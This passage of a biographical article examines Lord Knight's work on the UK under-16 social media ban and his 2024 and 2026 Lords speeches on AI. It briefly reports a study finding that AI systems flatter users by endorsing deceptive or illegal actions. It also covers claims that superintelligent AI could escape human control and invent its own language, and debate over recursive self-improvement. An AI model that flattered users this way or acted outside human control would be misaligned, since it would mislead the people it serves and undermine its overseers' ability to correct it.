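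The two sides settled on 28 April, when Nash accepted a binding commitment to restrict under-16s' access by age or by function. Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026) records him saying that it was "exactly what my amendment would have achieved". Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026) reports that the minister told peers the consultation had drawn more than 116,000 responses. On 15 June the government announced a ban in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). Some still feared that children would get round it, and one peer said that six in ten children in Australia were still on social media six months after its ban began.

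The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and the ban is due to start on 26 May 2027, about 13 months after the April settlement. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) explains that the ban will cover services that let users view other people's content and either have an endless feed or combine persuasive features, such as displayed likes, with prominent ways to interact. Addictive design, Knight's main target, therefore helps determine which platforms are covered, but the remedy is the age limit he opposed. Under-16s will still be able to use messaging apps, but the government expects the ban to cover Pinterest.

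## Speeches on artificial intelligence, 2024–2026

On 31 January 2024, Knight joined the Communications and Digital Committee, the Lords select committee on media, digital policy and the creative industries. He was still a member in June 2026. He gave his two fullest speeches on AI during those years, and his tone was much more alarmed in the second.

### Large language models, November 2024

According to Parallel Parliament's record, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who then chaired the committee, opened a debate on its report *Large language models and generative AI* on 21 November 2024. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Knight said he could recommend the report without "marking my own homework", because the committee had finished it before he joined. He told peers that none of his outside roles involved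 developing such models, though Century-Tech and Goodnotes used them in their products.

Knight's complaint about the "usual suspects" who handle technology law was about expertise. Most peers knew they did not understand the subject, so they left it alone. He said the regulars had "the confidence to be curious", but did not claim they understood it much better. Since AI would affect almost every sector, he wanted peers who knew those sectors to take part. Eighteen months later, more than 40 members spoke in the Archbishop of Canterbury's debate on AI, including a psychiatrist, three bishops and a former chief of the defence staff.

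Knight then asked whether Britain had "missed the boat" on the most advanced language models. According to Parallel Parliament's text of the speech, he said building them requires large markets, computing power and the energy to run it, affordable skilled people, plenty of good data and a lot of money. Britain was short of several of these. He thought it might do better to build applications on existing models and use its own data to develop models for public services such as health and education.

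Applications built on American models leave Britain dependent on American companies, which also worried Knight. He quoted a witness from Stability AI, who had told the committee that the world relied on one search company, two social media companies and three cloud providers. He therefore agreed with the committee that the government should explore a "sovereign" language model, one under national control, particularly for the public sector. He also wanted Britain to keep some capacity for whatever came next, such as generative AI combined with robotics or biotechnology.

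Knight was less precise about the creative industries. He said regulation was needed to protect them, and commended an Australian parliamentary committee's proposal for a 15 per cent levy on platforms' online advertising. The levy might raise about £500 million a year, which an independent body would distribute. Knight offered the idea to raise peers' ambitions and did not ask ministers to copy it. A levy on advertising would do little for a novelist whose books an AI company had used for training.

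Two days earlier, in the debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, he had called for a White Paper (a formal statement of government policy) covering the opportunities and risks of AI together. He repeated the request here.

Knight agreed with the committee that catastrophe was "not an imminent risk", but said it needed a regulatory response because AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity". He said superintelligent systems, with intellectual abilities beyond those of humans, would be far more dangerous than anything that existed. He noted that medicine and defence had guard-rails against risks to humanity, and asked whether AI should also have "flexible, risk-based rules".

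This is slightly at odds with his praise for the report, which had found that the previous government was moving towards too narrow a view of high-stakes AI safety. But Knight endorsed the more positive vision the committee proposed, which still took account of risk, and a government can pursue that while regulating the few companies that might build something uncontrollable. The report also addressed the danger. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a committee member when it was written, later recalled its "pretty loaded chapter on risk".

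Knight did not say how likely he thought extinction was or how soon it might come, which weakens his argument. Without some estimate, it is hard to tell how much attention from ministers would be too much. "Not imminent" is also less reassuring if a law takes several years to prepare and pass.

### The minister's reply

Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, gave Knight part of what he wanted. Parallel Parliament records him promising "new, binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models". The rules would apply to future systems, and existing regulators would deal with AI in their own sectors. The AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would get a legal footing.

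Vallance took no side on whether AI could cause human extinction, calling the question "hotly debated". He cited three prominent AI scientists. Yann LeCun of Meta thought such fears "preposterously ridiculous", Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront them, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. He said a central government team would consider whether AI might come to cause harm autonomously.

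The promise of binding rules was weaker than it looked, because Vallance said the existing voluntary arrangement for safety testing, in which companies chose to bring their models to the institute, was the correct one. He did not say what binding rules would require of companies. He called a sovereign model a crucial point but did not commit to building one. He set no date for a White Paper, although he said an "AI opportunities action plan" would appear very soon. That plan was meant to promote growth and adoption, so it would cover only half of what Knight had asked for.

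### AI companions

The Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, opened a debate on 5 June 2026 about the effect of AI on human relationships and society. Pope Leo XIV had just published an encyclical on the same subject. Knight spoke second (full text in Parallel Parliament, 2026). He declared his interests in Century-Tech, Goodnotes and, though he no longer had to, the Good Future Foundation. He also told peers that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped him summarise philosophical positions on relationships for the speech.

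He started with AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The journalist Joanna Stern had spent a year letting AI do nearly everything for her, and ended it determined that her children should never have "a relationship with a chatbot". Knight said many children already did, citing a survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16 in which 26 per cent "preferred the attention of an AI companion to real human connection". He wanted urgent action to stop a generation from festering in their bedrooms.

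The survey is *Boys and Bots* (2026) by Male Allies, an organisation that works with employers to involve men in gender equality. A research company put 11 questions online to 1,018 boys across the UK between 20 and 23 January 2026. The 26 per cent is the share of boys who found the attention and connection they got from chatbots "better than their real life". Knight's paraphrase is close, but he spoke of companions, while the finding was about chatbots in general. Separately, 36 per cent said that they preferred talking to AI over friends and family "at times".

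The company did not explain in its published findings how it recruited the boys, or whether the 26 per cent is a share of all of them or only of those who use chatbots. One headline is that 85 per cent of boys have had a conversation with a chatbot, but according to the text below it, that figure covers boys who have used one "or know someone who has". The survey was taken over four days, so it cannot show whether using chatbots makes boys lonely or being lonely leads them to use chatbots.

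Baroness Teather, a Liberal Democrat, cited better evidence in the same debate. Research in *Science* had found that AI systems endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or illegality. In some experiments, a single conversation with a flattering system made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. This supports Knight's general worry about relationships, but it does not show a mental health crisis. Lord Clement-Jones said AI companions could also give neurodivergent people a safe place to rehearse social situations.

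In the same survey, nearly half of the boys thought that AI use was growing because other outlets had been restricted, for example by age checks on adult websites. That is only their opinion, but it is the kind of displacement Knight had warned of in January when he argued against a social media age limit.

### Superintelligence and the brake

In 2024 Knight had said that catastrophe was not imminent, but he now told peers there was "a real risk" that companies would develop superintelligent systems that could act outside human control, invent their own language to work together and threaten human existence. He gave no evidence that such systems could invent a language. The only authority he named at that point was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who he said had called for "a brake" on AI the day before.

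Clark's request was more limited than that suggests. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the industry had an accelerator but no brake pedal, and that people should have the option of using one, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. He also wanted new regulations to give people confidence in the systems, MyJoyOnline reported. Anthropic had published a post the same day on "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human help. The company wanted the world to have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, but did not propose stopping at once. Knight's version was among the more careful ones. Lord Shinkwin, a Conservative, told the Lords that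 Anthropic had called for a global freeze.

Several peers who shared Knight's concern about AI objected to talk of superintelligence. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, said it "risks distracting us from the more immediate" problem of a few companies gaining wealth and control over essential infrastructure. Her criticism largely does not apply to Knight's speech, which was mostly about children, schools and work.

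A harder objection came from Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative, who said that if Britain tried to slow AI down, it would cede the power to shape it to countries whose values it might not share. She pointed out that Clark himself thought a slowdown would be immensely difficult, given commercial competition and rivalry with China. Anthropic compared the task with nuclear arms control and judged it harder, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Knight did not explain who would slow AI down or how anyone would check that others had done the same.

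He finished by asking the government and Parliament to "have backbone and regulate AI". He said some people might worry about the effect on a trade deal with the United States, but advised ministers to put society and children first. TechCentral.ie reported that President Trump had signed an order that week allowing the US government 30 days to review the most powerful models before release. The scheme was voluntary, but it weakened the argument that any British testing regime would offend the US government.

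Lord Frost, a former Conservative minister who now sits without a party, doubted that regulation could work at all. He thought some peers had a "fantastical belief in the powers of the British state" and that China would not follow Britain's rules. He preferred social pressure against treating machines as people. That might help with AI companions, but it offers little protection against a company that loses control of its system.

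### Schools and tests

Knight argued that testing trains pupils much as companies train AI models, to absorb content and produce predicted answers, a task "which AI does better". Young people can see this, he said, and lose hope whether or not they pass. He thought AI could free teachers for the human side of their job, but that curriculum, teaching methods and assessment also had to change to develop empathy, judgement and care. He wanted schools to produce people "who can craft, create and communicate".

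He had held this view for some time. In a Lords debate on youth unemployment on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said that the curriculum was training children "to be machines that will be outcompeted by better machines" (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The Edge Foundation, a charity that promotes vocational education, has quoted the remark. In the same speech Knight, who had defended national tests as schools minister, described his move to the employment department in 2009 as a culture shock. He said he had been "trotting out the rhetoric" about how brilliant schools were before meeting the young people they had failed.

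Baroness Spielman, a Conservative and former chief inspector of schools in England, put the opposing case in June 2026. "We must not abandon knowledge," she said. She argued that cognitive psychology shows people can think only with what they know, so knowledgeable and skilled young people will have better prospects whatever AI can do. She also feared that pupils would hand AI the mental work through which they learn. Teachers seem to share this fear. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, cited a National Education Union survey in which two-thirds of secondary teachers thought that AI had reduced pupils' critical thinking, though the survey did not measure pupils' abilities.

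Spielman has the stronger argument about knowledge. Calculators have done arithmetic better than children for decades, but children still need to learn it, because they cannot judge an answer in a subject they know nothing about. The judgement that Knight wants schools to cultivate depends on this knowledge. Chatbots also give supervised exams a new use, as one of the few occasions when a teacher can be sure that the work is the pupil's own.

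Knight makes a stronger case when he says that exams crowd out other things. Lord Baker of Dorking, a Conservative former education secretary, said in the 2022 debate that employers wanted teamwork, problem-solving and good communication, and that the curriculum taught none of them. A school can teach a lot of knowledge and still examine it less often. Knight did not say in June which tests he would drop, and his call six weeks later to "stop building exam factories" did not specify them either.

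He linked this to *Young People and Work*, a review by the former Labour minister Alan Milburn, which had just reported that about a million young people were not in education, employment or training. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister replying to the debate, said the causes were varied and AI's role was still uncertain.

### A "relational economy"

Knight said that nobody yet knew what AI would do to work, but he predicted that robots and software would take over more screen-based jobs, production and services. People would then need to thrive in what he called a "relational economy". He said customers already wanted authenticity, live performance and bespoke products, and he expected future jobs to come more from "human contact, unique service and quirky creation" than from data centres or software development.

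Lord Johnson of Lainston, a Conservative who declared investments in AI companies, similarly predicted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that artisans would flourish while lawyers, accountants and even doctors lost their work to machines. He was delighted by the prospect, though he expected severe disruption.

Lord Markham, the Conservative science spokesman, was more sceptical about forecasting. He said that nobody a century ago could have imagined software engineers or personal trainers, and that the jobs of 2050 may be just as hard to picture. He also expected AI companions and robotic carers to provide comfort and practical help to millions of people. Care is one of the largest kinds of work based on human contact, so robotic carers that never tire or lose patience would compete directly with the workers Knight thinks are safest.

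Knight's own speech contains the same difficulty. He warned that a quarter of boys preferred a machine's attention to a person's, and a few minutes later predicted that people would pay more for the human touch. Both could be true, for different people or services, but the first makes the second less certain. One of his examples was the kitchen table at a restaurant, "for those who can afford it", and fewer people will be able to afford it if office workers lose their salaries. He did not estimate how many jobs human contact could support, or at what wages.

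### UK law in December 2026

Britain still has no general AI law. In January 2025 the government said it would consult on a bill to regulate AI and put the testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, on a legal footing. In the June debate, Lord Taylor of Warwick, who sits without a party, asked why nearly 18 months had passed without action and why the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, had not mentioned an AI bill.

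Lloyd did not really answer him. She said the government's approach was "context-based", so regulators who know a sector deal with AI where people use it. Ministers had written to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable safe innovation. This approach is sensible for a tool that reads medical scans, but it does not cover the danger Knight raised in both speeches, because no sector regulator is responsible for a company that loses control of a model while developing it. The binding requirements Vallance promised in 2024 were meant for such companies. Until those requirements exist, the institute depends on developers' co-operation.

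Knight has got more of what he wanted for children. Lloyd told peers that ministers had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, and were examining children's use of chatbots and addictive features. The government has also criminalised AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images or intimate images without consent. These measures do not directly stop a lawful chatbot from posing as a child's best friend.

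Government policy matches his preference for public-service applications reasonably well. The government plans to give up to eight organisations as much as £300,000 each to build AI tutoring tools, which could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. A sovereign AI unit has about £500 million to invest in British companies and to give them access to computing power and data. However, Lloyd did not announce a national language model. In November 2025 a peer had pointed out that Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland already had their own, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Peers had also argued that people should benefit from the value of their creative labour. Kidron later said, in June, that the government had repeatedly rejected measures to secure democratic control over AI.

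A British AI bill does not look close. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue this through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that he wants international principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. That order is defensible, since the companies Knight worries about are mostly American or Chinese and an international agreement could reach them where they work. But it also means Britain has to wait for other governments before legislating, and Knight had asked ministers to regulate even if the US government objected.
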